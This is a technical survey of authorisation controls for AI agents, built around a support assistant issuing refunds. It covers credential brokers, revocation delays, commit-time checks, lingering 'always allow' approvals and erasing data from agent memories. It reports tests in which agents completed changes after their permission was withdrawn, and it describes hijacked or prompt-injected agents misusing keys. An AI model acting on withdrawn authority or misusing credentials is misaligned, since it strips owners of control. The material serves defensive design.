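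Kenney and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their own product. They scored each threat by likelihood and impact, up to a maximum of 25. They judged that the broker reduces the score for a secret pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, but the score for a connector with too many permissions only from 20 to 15. These scores are expert judgements rather than measurements, but the difference makes sense because hiding a key doesn't change what it permits.

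Docker keeps private SSH keys on the host, but by default it lets programs in many of its sandboxes ask the host to sign with them. A hijacked program can't copy a key, but it can use the key for any login that the network rules permit. CapSeal's broker runs the remote command itself instead of letting the agent use the key, and it does so only if the computer, user and command match what the permission allows.

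A broker should therefore check more than the destination. CapSeal, for example, can restrict a web request's method, address, path, size and structure, and limit the number of calls. For Dana's request, the broker should only allow creating a refund, with the same limits on order, amount, time and number of uses that the policy gate sets.

CapSeal's tests don't show how well such limits work. The researchers prompted agents to use their keys at forbidden destinations or for forbidden commands, but none succeeded, even without the CapSeal broker.

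The limits also depend on every request going through the broker, because the key itself can still do everything it could before. Mittal and Thakkar (2026), in *Defining Purpose-Limited Secrets*, call this "mediation" and contrast it with "confinement", in which the secret itself can't perform other operations. They designed a payment token that authorises one charge at one merchant, up to a maximum amount and within a set period. Its holder can narrow but not widen these terms, and spending the token twice reveals the account that withdrew it. If the payment service offers restricted keys, the firm should give the broker the narrowest one that works, so that a bug in the broker exposes less.

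Neither approach can limit the reason for a payment. Mittal and Thakkar point out that the same 50 dollars paid to the same merchant could settle an invoice or pay a bribe. Similarly, a broker can't detect whether Dana and the buyer have agreed to split a fraudulent refund on order 1182.

Yu and colleagues' protocol, SUDP, limits misuse by requiring approval for each operation. The assistant proposes the exact refund, and Dana approves it with an authenticator such as a passkey. Her approval applies only to that refund and carries the key that the broker needs to unlock the stored secret. A hijacked assistant can propose a refund of order 2044 but can't carry it out without Dana's approval. This works well for occasional refunds, but a clerk who had to approve hundreds of operations a day would probably stop reading the requests. SUDP also needs special hardware to protect the secret, while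 it is in use, from someone who can read the broker's memory.

### Leaving out other data

Private data that grants no access can often stay out of the context too, so that an injection can't make the model disclose it. To refund order 1182, the model needs the order number, the amount and the relevant policy, but not the buyer's phone number or card details. The email tool can take the buyer's address from the order record, so the model only has to write the message.

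*SecureClaw* (2026) gives the agent's software a random identifier, called an opaque handle, in place of each sensitive value, much as FIDES hides untrusted text. Trusted components keep the value and release it only in an explicit step. SecureClaw's security proof assumes that an attacker fully controls the agent's software, which is more power than a successful prompt injection gives.

Handles hide some useful information from the model. If it sees only a handle for the buyer's email address, it can't notice that the buyer typed "gmial" instead of "gmail". Ordinary code can check for that mistake, but only if a developer anticipated it. The firm should therefore start by removing the fields that the task never uses, then use handles for sensitive values that a tool still needs.

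Shortening a long conversation carries a similar risk. Anthropic reports that irreversible decisions about what to keep in the context can cause failures, because it is hard to know what later steps will need. Managed Agents keeps a complete log of each session outside the context and lets the agent's software retrieve parts of it. This makes it safer to shorten the context, but anything retrieved from the log can reach the model again. Retrieval from the log therefore needs the same permission checks as any other search, and the application has to remove any pasted key from a message before logging it.

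## Withdrawing permission before an action takes effect

Even if an assistant never sees a key, it can keep using a permission after someone withdraws it. When North withdraws Dana's access to the order archive at noon, the assistant may still hold a token issued at 11:50 or be halfway through a task it began at 11:58.

Revocation means withdrawing a permission before it would have expired. A permission can also end in other ways, and each requires the checking software to know something different:

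| How it ends | Example | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The refund token reaches 11:52:30 | The time |
| Used-up budget | The one permitted refund has gone through | A count of earlier uses |
| Changed policy | North lowers the refund limit to 30 euros | The current rules |
| Revocation | North withdraws Dana's archive access at noon | A current record of withdrawals |

A signed token contains its expiry time, so any service with a clock can check whether it has expired. The number of calls remaining and the token's revocation status can change after the issuer signs it. In AgentCap, Suresh and Gao therefore put the initial call budget in the token and have the gateway track the remaining calls and any revocations.

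Changing a policy doesn't necessarily revoke permissions already granted. If the policy engine applies the new refund limit only when it issues tokens, older tokens keep the old limit until they expire. To apply the new limit immediately, the firm has to revoke those tokens or check the policy at every use. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes recalculating an agent's authority whenever something relevant changes and checking it again at each consequential action.

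### Three ways to revoke, and their delays

In Redell's 1974 method, the owner hands out a capability for an intermediary, which the owner can later destroy. In the support assistant, the intermediary could be a record on the firm's server. The assistant's software holds only a reference to the record, and the server looks the record up at every call. If the firm deletes the record, the next lookup fails. The drawbacks are that each call needs an extra lookup and that all calls fail when the server is down.

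The receiving service can check a self-contained token on its own, without the lookup. But *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) warns that revoking such a token is extremely hard or even impossible. One remedy is a revocation list, which the issuer sends out or the services fetch at regular intervals. Another is to let tokens expire after, say, five minutes and to refuse renewal once the owner has withdrawn the permission.

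If a token lasts L seconds and the owner withdraws the permission r seconds after issue, the token keeps working for another L − r seconds. Here is the delay for two lifetimes:

| | 30-second token | One-hour token |
|---|---|---|
| Issued | 11:59:50 | 11:50:00 |
| Expires | 12:00:20 | 12:50:00 |
| Still works after noon for | 20 seconds | 50 minutes |
| Longest possible delay | 30 seconds | 60 minutes |
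| Average delay | 15 seconds | 30 minutes |
| Most lookups in that time, at one every 2 seconds | 15 | 1,800 |
| Tokens needed in an eight-hour day | 960 | 8 |

The averages are based on the assistant renewing its token as soon as the old one expires, so the withdrawal is equally likely at any point in a token's life.

A revocation list shortens the delay to

min(L − r, D)

where D is the time until the checking service learns of the withdrawal. If the order service fetches the list once a minute, a one-hour token can outlive its permission by about a minute. The same list does much less for a 30-second token, which will often expire before the next fetch.

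*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials, in which a parent agent must regularly prove that it is still running. If the proofs stop, the credentials of the agents below it lapse. Those credentials still work for a short "zombie window" after the parent stops, and its length depends on the interval between proofs and on how well the clocks agree.

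### Revocations that arrive but have no effect

A revocation message can reach its destination without stopping anything. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the process into six stages:

1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. It queues a message.
3. A receiver acknowledges the message.
4. The receiver verifies and stores it.
5. Every gateway that might accept the permission starts refusing it.
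6. No action under that permission takes effect during a set observation period.

The researchers tested a system with eight gateways and two receivers, each responsible for four of the gateways. They cut the connection between one receiver and its gateways and then revoked a permission. In all 30 rounds, the receiver acknowledged and stored the revocation message, but its four gateways still let through all 112 of their calls. These were about half of the 225 calls in the whole system because the researchers divided the calls that way, so the share isn't an estimate of how often revocation fails.

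They repeated the test with an agent that chose its own calls. When the revocation reached every gateway, the gateways refused all 31 of the agent's later calls. When it didn't, the gateways allowed 344 calls, which made 145 changes.

A gateway that is cut off cannot receive revocations, but it can still reject expired tokens because checking expiry requires only a clock. A firm that relies on revocation lists should therefore also give its tokens short lifetimes.

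Work that is already in a queue is harder to stop. Suppose the assistant schedules an export of North's orders at 11:55, to run at 12:30. At noon the firm cancels the task, shuts down the program that started it and revokes its token. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why the export may run anyway. Cancelling a task is often only a request that it stop. Shutting down one program doesn't affect jobs on other machines. Revoking a token may not revoke credentials derived from it, or stop a job that the queue has already accepted and won't check again.

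Their protocol first retires the original permission, so that nobody can derive new ones from it. Each service that could still carry out old work then blocks the permission at the point where the work takes effect. Finally, the system accounts for every job that got through before the block. If a service can't supply the evidence, the result is "indeterminate", and a timeout never counts as success. In their scripted tests, cancelling the task or retiring the permission at its source didn't stop a scheduled action, but adding the block at the service did.

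Withdrawing Dana's permission should not delete everything started under it, because a manager with separate access might need the same export. Zhu and Wang let shared work continue if the system explicitly moves it to the other permission. Zhou and Zhang's VERA system similarly keeps access to a shared agent as long as one independent chain of permission remains valid.

### The gap between checking and acting

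Even a check against live records can be out of date by the time the action happens. Suppose North lets only staff with archive access make refunds, so Dana loses the right to refund order 1182 when that access ends at noon. The gateway approves the refund at 11:59:59, and the payment service pays it at 12:00:01. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

Comparing version numbers doesn't help here. Many services do this so they can refuse to change a record that someone else has edited since the caller last read it, but order 1182 is the same before and after noon, and only Dana's permission has changed.

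Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes commit-time authorisation. Every action needs at least one complete, current justification for its exact effect, and the service checks this in the same indivisible step that makes the change. A justification has up to five parts:

| Part | For Dana's refund |
|---|---|
| Live grant | Dana's confirmation of this refund, which nobody has withdrawn |
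| Current premises | Dana still has archive access, and order 1182 hasn't changed since the confirmation |
| Completed dependencies | The fraud check has finished |
| Exact binding | The call has the order, amount and receiving account that Dana confirmed |
| Eligible path | Nobody has cancelled the task |

The grant and the binding are compulsory, and the policy for each kind of action determines which of the others apply.

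In Santos-Grueiro's system, CommitGate, trusted software first collects signed facts from the services responsible for them. CommitGate then looks for one justification in which every required part holds. This result is provisional, so the service that makes the change checks again as it writes. A database can check and write in a single transaction, which either happens completely or not at all. If the permission and refund records are in one database, the refund fails if North withdraws permission before the transaction and stands if North withdraws it afterward.

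If a manager has separately approved the same refund, the loss of Dana's permission needn't stop it. The manager's approval can serve as the grant in a second complete justification.

### Two valid facts that make a false permission

The parts of a justification must be valid together, not just separately. In Santos-Grueiro's example, a support ticket's version number rises with each edit, and the policy requires a live approval given for the current version.

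| Event | Ticket version | Approval 3 | Approval 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner gives approval 3 | 7 | Live, for version 7 | – |
| Someone edits the ticket | 8 | Live, for version 7 | – |
| The owner gives approval 4 | 8 | Live, for version 7 | Live, for version 8 |
| The owner withdraws approval 4 | 8 | Live, for version 7 | Withdrawn |

A poorly designed checker tests separately whether any approval is live and whether any record matches the ticket's current version, version 8. Approval 3 passes the first test and the record that came with approval 4 passes the second, so the checker allows the change. But approval 3 is for an old version and the owner has withdrawn approval 4, so no live approval covers changing version 8.

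The correct rule is that one justification J must satisfy every part p:

∃J ∀p valid(J, p)

The careless checker only requires that each part is valid in some justification:

∀p ∃J valid(J, p)

CommitGate prevents this mixing by requiring each fact to carry its justification's identifier. When Santos-Grueiro removed that requirement in a test, CommitGate accepted the false permission. This kind of failure has appeared only in constructed cases. It is most likely in systems where one service stores approvals and another stores version numbers, as might happen at a support firm.

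Santos-Grueiro also proved in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, that each change made under this scheme has a complete justification at that moment. The proofs make several assumptions:

- Every protected change goes through the service that does the final check.
- The check and the change happen in one indivisible step.
- The services that supply facts are honest, never reuse an identifier, and record the version that was current at approval.
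- Nobody can forge their signatures.

The policy must also list every fact that matters. If a developer forgets to list archive access, Dana's refund passes every check after noon, and the proof still holds. The proofs cover a model of the system, not the Python programs used in the experiments.

### Evidence from products and tests

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for flaws, since fixed, in three agent products (Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code). In 12, the approval never covered what the product did. For example, Cursor showed the user a command without some of its arguments, and Claude Code ran the latest version of a plugin although the user had approved a specific earlier one. In the other five, something changed after the approval. For example, OpenClaw ran a script that someone had rewritten since the user approved it, and carried out a queued action after the operator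 had tightened the policy.

The 17 advisories suggest that binding an approval to the exact action deserves at least as much attention as fast revocation. However, 13 of them concern OpenClaw, so they don't show how common such flaws are across products.

A second study tested whether agents notice that they have lost permission. Five models worked through 18 tasks on local services. The prompt allowed a change only while the owner's approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. Each model had 36 runs in each of these three setups, with no final check at the service. The table shows how many runs ended with the task complete but the change unauthorised.

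| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Runs in which it used the tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider's safety filter refused many of the requests.

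The notice worked very well for the three strongest models. Qwen failed 15 times with a notice, 12 of them because it sent the final change together with the preparation step, before the notice could arrive. The status tool helped GPT-5.6 Sol, which nearly always used it, but helped the others much less. Without a signal, the agent could not detect some changes. But in 14 of the 36 runs, its ordinary reading tools would have revealed the change, and the four models with complete results still made unauthorised changes in 8 to 13 of those runs.

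No unauthorised change went through when the service did a final check, but this follows from the design, because the service and the scoring program applied the same rule. What the agents did after a refusal is a more useful measure. When there was a permitted way to finish, such as reading the record again, GPT-5.6 Sol found it in 30 of 42 runs, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9.

Benchmarks that score only task completion can miss actions taken after permission is withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro took three tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, and withdrew permission just before the agent's first change. Four of the five models still made the change in every run, and the benchmark's scorer gave them full marks.

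LangChain's approval add-on pauses for a decision and then runs the approved call without consulting the model or checking the permission again, so the agent has no chance to respond to a change made during the pause. In tests where the owner changed something during that pause, all 28 calls took effect without permission. With CommitGate added, the application refused all 28 calls in the matching runs.

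CommitGate's first check took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than that of a simpler program applying the same policy. The whole process took 47 to 57 milliseconds, of which CommitGate accounted for less than 1 millisecond on average. Most of the time presumably goes on contacting the services and storing records, so a firm that currently makes no such check would face a larger delay, though still a small one compared with the seconds a model takes to respond.

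### Reservations between two services

A single transaction works only if one service controls both the permission and the change. North's permission records may be on the support firm's server, while an outside company runs the payment service. Santos-Grueiro's answer is a reservation, which works once and only for a short time:

1. At 11:59:58, the permission service checks the full justification for Dana's refund.
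2. It issues a signed reservation for 40 euros on order 1182, with the order's current version number, a ten-second lifetime and an identifier that nobody can use twice.
3. The assistant's host passes the reservation to the payment service.
4. The payment service checks the reservation, marks it as used and records the refund in one transaction.

If North withdraws Dana's permission at noon, the payment service may still accept the reservation until 12:00:08 because it doesn't check with the permission service again. If the reservation lasts τ seconds and each service's clock is within ε seconds of the correct time, the payment can happen at most τ + 2ε seconds after the reservation is issued. Stopping it sooner would require a way to cancel reservations or a transaction that covers both services.

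Santos-Grueiro compares this with CONTINUITY, a system that checks again for revocation when the change happens and so refuses it in this case. But CONTINUITY also accepted a permit for version 7 of a ticket that had reached version 8.

A very short reservation may expire before anyone can use it. In a desktop test with 16 simultaneous workers, almost none of the 100-millisecond reservations succeeded, because the client program took a median of 342 milliseconds to pass one on. With a separate process for each worker on cloud machines, about 96% succeeded within 100 milliseconds and nearly all within 300. When all 16 workers tried to change the same record, only one succeeded, however long the reservations lasted, because the first change gave the record a new version number and the other reservations were for the old one.

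For refunds, a reservation of about a second would be a reasonable start. The firm would have to accept that a withdrawal may come a second too late, but that matters much less than the 50-minute delay that the one-hour token leaves.

### "Always allow" and permissions without an end

Many approvals last because the user clicked "always allow". *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how eight coding agents store approvals and finds that some carry over to later tasks and sessions. OpenCode stores rules that match an exact command, Codex stores rules that match the beginning of a command, and Goose stores rules that cover a whole tool. In tests on AgentDojo, leftover approvals raised the success rate of prompt injections by up to 35.1 percentage points.

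*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the software around a model, recommends storing "always allow" approvals where the model can't write, so that the model can't grant itself more. A narrow rule is safest, but the user is asked for permission more often. On a phone, where the description of a rule's scope doesn't fit on the screen, the guide recommends treating "always allow" as "allow once".

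In the support assistant, an "always allow refunds" option would turn Dana's decision about one 40-euro refund into a standing permission for every order at North. The application could instead offer "allow for this order" with an end date, and provide a page where Dana can see and withdraw earlier approvals.

Another solution is to end a permission when the part of the task that needed it is over. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, built a system for coding agents called Portico that does this. Suppose an agent has to change one file and then needs temporary access to a second:

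1. The agent requests the second file, and Portico checks the request against a written contract for the task.
2. Portico issues a temporary handle, which works only while Portico's own record of it is live.
3. The agent uses the handle to read or edit the file.
4. A trusted event, such as a passed test that Portico itself started, closes the record.
5. Portico removes the handle from the agent's options and refuses any later attempt to use it.

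This is Redell's intermediary, except that it switches off automatically. The model's statements about whether a step is finished don't affect whether the handle stays open.

Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that issued the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed the same work. Afterwards, Portico refused all ten attempts to read a file again. It also refused all six scripted attempts to write with an old handle. The other version allowed every attempt. These tests confirm that the mechanism works as designed, but they don't measure how often agents misuse old permissions.

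In further tests on real software projects, Portico completed 31 of 42 tasks, compared with all 42 without withdrawal. Some contracts closed a permission too early or provided no trusted way to reopen it, and sometimes the model didn't ask for a new one. Portico's approach would probably fail more often on a request such as "sort out this week's complaints", which has no clear end, than on a refund, which ends when the payment service confirms it.

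A permission can also outlast the circumstances in which someone gave it. Suppose the support firm replaces the assistant's model at 11:30, or the assistant saves an instruction from a web page as a rule for future work. Dana's earlier approval was for an assistant that behaved differently. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, call this the problem of authorisation continuity. Their proposal fixes two things when the user grants a permission. The first is a list of changes that the permission may survive. Any other change suspends it, even if the next action would be harmless. The second is a ceiling B on what the agent may ever do under that permission. If the system proposes a set of permissions P, the agent gets only

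P ∩ B

The system can always reduce the agent's permissions, but it needs evidence to expand them within the ceiling. A record of successful refunds might count as such evidence, but it can never justify raising the ceiling, because the agent partly controls its own record.

The idea is sensible, but Zhang and Zhang haven't tested it, and its usefulness depends heavily on which changes suspend permissions. If every saved memory suspended Dana's, the assistant would constantly ask for new ones, while a list that covered almost nothing would be pointless. A practical list for the support firm might include a new model, a new tool and any change to the policy gate, since these are rare and easy for ordinary code to detect.

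The user's situation can change too. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* recommends that standards bodies separate the lifetime of a credential from that of the task, and that systems check, when an action happens, whether the person behind it can still redirect or revoke it. If Dana schedules a month of refunds and then leaves North, renewing the assistant's credentials on time shouldn't keep those refunds going.

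## Removing data already copied into memories and summaries

When North withdraws Dana's access to the order archive at noon, new searches fail, but the assistant may already have copied some of the archive's contents. Suppose Dana asked about order 1182 at 11:50. By noon, the buyer's address and refund history are in the open conversation and in the application's summary of it. The assistant may also have saved a memory such as "the buyer of order 1182 often reports damage". The search index then holds an embedding of that memory, and an attacker can recover much of the text from the embedding. Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking access can block future reads, but information a workflow has already stored needs its own controls.

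Those controls can have three different aims:

| Aim | When North needs it | What the system has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Stop future use | Dana loses access, but colleagues keep theirs | Keep the copies out of Dana's context |
| Delete the copies | The buyer asks North to erase personal data | Make every copy unreadable for everyone |
| Undo the influence | The delivery note turns out to contain an injection | Find and redo what the assistant did because of it |

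*Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey, distinguishes forgetting, which makes a search less likely to return a memory, from deleting, which changes what remains in storage. A forgotten memory can therefore still be in storage. Ding and colleagues found that deletion in agent memory usually changes only what retrieval returns.

### Memories marked as revoked

Many memory systems mark an outdated fact as invalid instead of deleting it, so administrators can still see the history. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether five such systems act on the mark. They stored an old policy that allowed a harmful action, such as sending personal data to outside vendors, and a new policy that forbade it. Then they asked nine models an ordinary question about the subject.

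Graphiti by default, and mem0 with its usual filter switched off, returned the old policy along with the new one and ranked the old one first. The agents took the harmful action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. Telling the model to disregard outdated facts reduced this rate only to 37.2%, because nothing in the context identified which fact was outdated. Filtering out the marked records before the search returned them reduced the rate to zero.

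However, a filter works only if the old policy has been marked. When the researchers supplied the new policy as plain text and left each system to detect the contradiction, three of the five never marked the old policy. A fourth, Zep, marked it in six of nine scenarios but didn't show the mark to the application.

*ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check that also covers derived memories. Each source has a counter that increases by one when its owner revokes it, and every summary stores the counter values of all its direct and indirect sources. When a summary is about to enter the context or supply a tool's argument, the system compares the stored values with the current ones and stops trusting the summary if any counter has since increased. Nobody has to find all the copies in advance. The current counters are stored outside the backups, so restoring an old backup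 doesn't make a revoked summary valid again. ClawMMU is still a design, so there are no test results.

A counter invalidates a memory for everyone. This suits a forged invoice but not Dana's case, because Dana's colleagues are still allowed to use the archive. The read rules in *Collaborative Memory* work better here because they check a memory's sources against each reader's current permissions.

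### Deleting a message and everything that followed from it

Asking an assistant to forget something rarely deletes it. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, gave six memory systems 135 requests to forget information. To succeed, a system had to remove the requested information, resist simple attempts to extract it and keep unrelated memories. No system succeeded on more than 1.5% of the requests, and most succeeded on none.

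*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, September 2026) found similar failures in commercial assistants. Copilot, for example, removed a fact from its saved memories but later used it because it was still in the chat history. In Gemini, a user could delete the messages that mentioned Paris, but the assistant's other replies still revealed where the user lived.

Ohrimenko's solution, DeLLM, deletes a message and every reply that the model wrote with that message in its context. It then does the same for each of those replies. If m is a message, the set to delete is

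Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(m′) for every m′ whose context included m

DeLLM records these links as the conversation proceeds and follows them to find the whole set. But most assistants include the previous exchange in every prompt, so each reply depends on the one before, and deleting one message deletes the rest of the conversation. DeLLM avoids this by giving the model at most five earlier messages, chosen for their similarity to the new question.

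In a test with 100 invented people, DeLLM correctly answered 100% of questions about a fact before deletion and 2.5% afterwards, close to the score of a model with no memory. An ordinary assistant told to forget the fact still answered at least 96% correctly. DeLLM kept essentially all the other facts. Removing as much by deleting messages based on similarity lowered accuracy on the other facts to about 26%, because so many messages had to be deleted.

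The smaller context made some answers worse. On one set of long conversations, accuracy fell from 84% to 79% with one model and from 76% to 69% with another. On a set with longer messages, accuracy rose with both. The tests used two small models, and each request identified the exact message to delete, which real users often won't do.

DeLLM also doesn't link separate messages from the user. Someone who deletes "I live in Paris" may have mentioned running beside the Seine in another message. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how much such messages reveal. They wrote 456 secrets into long conversations, along with ordinary messages that together implied the secrets without stating them. For example, a contract might name a firm, a filing might name the firm's owner, and a dinner booking might name the owner's spouse.

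After the researchers deleted each message that stated a secret, along with everything derived from it, a model could still work out 85–99% of the secrets from the remaining evidence. When a model chose ten more messages to delete, 39–76% were still recoverable, although deleting the right three would have been enough on average. The researchers planted this evidence deliberately, so real conversations may reveal less. Still, deleting a record and everything derived from it doesn't guarantee that nobody can infer what it contained.

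### MemoRepair's withdrawal and rebuilding

Deleting every descendant can destroy a lot of useful work. Suppose the buyer of order 1182 asks North for erasure, and the order is one of 20 in a summary of the month's damaged parcels. The other 19 are enough to write a new summary. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, a paper from May, describe a system that does this:

1. It follows the provenance records from the deleted item to everything derived from it, and immediately withholds all of it from the agent.
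2. It looks for a way to rebuild each withheld item, such as repeating a calculation or having a model write a new summary from the remaining sources.
3. It decides which items are worth rebuilding.
4. It tests each new version and returns it to service only if it passes.

The third step is an optimisation problem. Let xᵢ be 1 if the system rebuilds item i and 0 if it doesn't, wᵢ the item's value and cᵢ the cost of rebuilding it. The system maximises

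Σ (wᵢ − λcᵢ) xᵢ

on the condition that it also rebuilds anything item i needs. The operator chooses λ, which sets how much cost counts against value. A standard graph algorithm finds the best answer exactly.

Zhao and colleagues compared MemoRepair with six existing memory systems. After a source was deleted, corrected or replaced, those six systems left 69.8–94.3% of the affected items available to the agent. MemoRepair left none, which follows from its first step as long as the provenance records are complete. When 1% of the links between items were missing, 17.7% of the affected items stayed available, rising to 61.8% when 5% were missing.

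After a deletion, MemoRepair restored only 22.4% of the items it classified as repairable on one benchmark and 5.1% on the other. Trying every possible repair would have restored only slightly more, 24.6% and 5.5%, because many items can't be rebuilt without the deleted source. For example, a memory about this one buyer's habits has nothing left to support it. When a source was corrected instead of deleted, MemoRepair restored 45.1% and 33.1%, because the corrected source could replace the old one.

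If the firm has also trained a model on the data, the model may still reproduce it after the firm repairs the memory store. Machine unlearning changes the model to remove the influence of particular training data, but it leaves any copies in the memory store. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) found that for five of six model versions, adding memory improved answers to questions about data that unlearning was supposed to remove.

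### Keys that depend on the sources' keys

MemoRepair controls what the agent can use, but not what remains on disk. Databases often leave deleted rows in unused space until something overwrites them, and backups still contain them. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, November 2026) found that mem0 even writes the text of a deleted memory to a history file. In the paper's test, mem0 deleted every memory about two messages containing three secrets, but all three secrets were still in mem0's files.

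A common remedy is to encrypt each item with its own key and destroy the key instead of the data. That also makes the copies in backups unreadable. But a summary of the item has a different key, so anyone with that key can still read it. Ameur and colleagues' system, LinEra, solves this by computing each derived memory's key from the keys of its sources, which it calls parents. In simplified form, the keys for order 1182 would be

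```
key(order record) = F(S, "record 1182")
key(summary)      = H(key(order record), key(Dana's message), F(S, "summary 7"))
key(memory)       = H(key(summary), F(S, "memory 3"))
```

S is a master secret, F uses it to compute a separate value for each item, and H combines its inputs so that nobody can compute the result without all of them. To erase the order record, LinEra replaces S with a new secret that gives the same value for every item except "record 1182". Nobody can then compute the record's key or the keys of the summary and the memory, which depend on it, so LinEra doesn't have to find the copies. Each derived item also has its own value, so LinEra can erase a faulty summary without erasing its sources.

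The master secret is the root of a tree, and each leaf is the value for one item. Each node above the leaves produces two children, and nobody can compute a parent from its children. To erase a leaf, LinEra discards the nodes on the path from the root to that leaf and keeps the nodes that branch directly off that path. Every other leaf can still be computed from one of the kept nodes.

LinEra has to identify each memory's parents. Its strict rule treats everything in the model's context when it wrote the memory as a parent. A looser rule includes only the three items whose embeddings are closest to the memory's.

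### The planted-secret test and the cost of strict erasure

Ameur and colleagues planted 35 secrets, such as door codes, in 128 conversation sessions. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, summarized the sessions and extracted facts from them. The researchers then erased the 35 messages containing the secrets and gave an attacker every file and all the current keys. They repeated the test with a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, and 71 secrets.

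| Method | Recovered, of 35 | Recovered, of 71 | Items erased in the first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 35 | 70 | 35 |
| A key for each item | 22 | 67 | 35 |
| A key for each group of five sessions | 22 | 67 | 35 |
| LinEra, looser rule | 3 | 13 | 56 |
| LinEra, strict rule | 0 | 0 | 526 |

The counts include cases in which the attacker learned only a secret's topic, such as the existence of a door code. When each item had its own key, the attacker could read the exact secret in 14 of the 35 cases and 60 of the 71. The larger model copied secrets into its notes more often, so a better model doesn't reduce the problem. The zeros for the strict rule are consistent with the researchers' security proof, which assumes that the system records every parent.

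The last column shows the price. If a memory has f source messages and users delete a random share p of all messages, the chance that LinEra erases the memory is

1 − (1 − p)^f

If each source has a 1% chance of being deleted, a memory with four sources has about a 4% chance of being erased, and one with 140 sources has about a 76% chance. Memories can easily have that many sources when the system summarises whole sessions and also shows the model earlier summaries. In the larger test, the average memory had about 180 sources, and deleting 1% of messages erased 73% of derived memories. The small model's result was similar, at 74.8%.

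Writing memories from four messages at a time, without earlier summaries, reduced this loss to 3.8%. It also gave better answers, scoring 31.8 for word overlap with the correct answer before any deletion and 30.7 after losing 1% of messages. The session-level version's score fell from 27.8 to 13.8. Rewriting the lost memories from the surviving messages took 19 minutes of computing and brought the score back to 27.9.

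A support firm that expects erasure requests should therefore write each memory from a small amount of text. This applies even if the firm doesn't use LinEra, because deletion with DeLLM or MemoRepair also spreads through shared contexts. LinEra is unsuitable for the noon change because destroying a key would also take the archive's data away from Dana's colleagues.

### A conversation that is open at noon

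At 12:10, Dana writes another message in the conversation that began at 11:50. The application rebuilds the context for each response, so it can check every piece before sending it to the model. The record of order 1182 now fails the check. Any reply or summary that the model wrote while the record was in its context should also fail.

*Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a system does less than this. In 280 simulated sessions, an agent read a piece of information, used it in later steps and then had to forget it. The table gives the range across three sets of tasks.

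| What the system did | Sessions that leaked the information | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86–100% | |
| Deleted the stored memory | 86–100% | The conversation still contains it |
| Told the model to forget | 0–72% | Leaked in every session under more probing questions |
| Removed the original passage | 39–94% | Later replies and summaries repeat it |
| Removed the passage and everything derived from it | 0% | Also removes steps the agent still needs |
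| Restarted without the passage | 0% | Repeats the whole session |
| Replayed the session from where the passage entered | 0% | Needs a record of where it entered |

Searching the replies for the forgotten text can miss its influence. In another test, the agent chose between two similar providers after the user withdrew a preference against one of them. An agent that had never seen the preference avoided that provider 32% of the time. When only the original passage was removed, the agent avoided the provider 80% of the time without ever mentioning the preference.

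Replay works because everything before the passage is the same as it would have been without it. If a session has T steps and the passage entered at step τ, the system has to redo

T − τ + 1

steps. In a 40-step conversation where the order record entered at step 31, that means 10 steps instead of 40. Replay recomputed 133 tokens on average, compared with 1,235 for a full restart. But a restart with an ordinary prefix cache needed only 202, so most of the saving doesn't require the new method.

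For the support assistant, a sensible default is to recheck the sources at every turn and drop the record and everything the model wrote after reading it. Dana can then continue from what remains. If the record entered the conversation near the start, or the application didn't keep track of sources, the application should begin a new conversation. A full replay is worth the effort only when later steps did work that Dana still needs. The replay has to simulate any refund already issued so that the buyer isn't paid twice.

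Dana's own messages complicate all of these options, because Dana may have typed the buyer's address into the chat after reading the record. Yao and colleagues' replay assumes that the user would have written the same messages even without reading the record. The application can drop Dana's later messages too, but it can't stop Dana from typing the address again from memory.

### What has already left the system

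No deletion method affects what Dana has read on the screen, an email the assistant has sent to the buyer, or an order record it has sent to an outside fraud-checking service. Zhou and Zhang conclude that the meaning of revocation must depend on how far an operation has progressed. For example, the application can cancel the email before it goes out, but can only send a correction afterwards.

The firm can log which data went to which recipient. If the buyer asks for erasure, North then knows whom to ask to delete their copies, although it has no technical way to make them comply. The log should identify the order and the fields without repeating their contents, or it becomes another copy to delete.

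A provenance log can also help find decisions that relied on bad data. If an injected note led to a wrong refund on order 2044, deleting the note doesn't reverse the refund, but the log can show which other refunds relied on the same note. A person can then review those refunds and try to recover the money.
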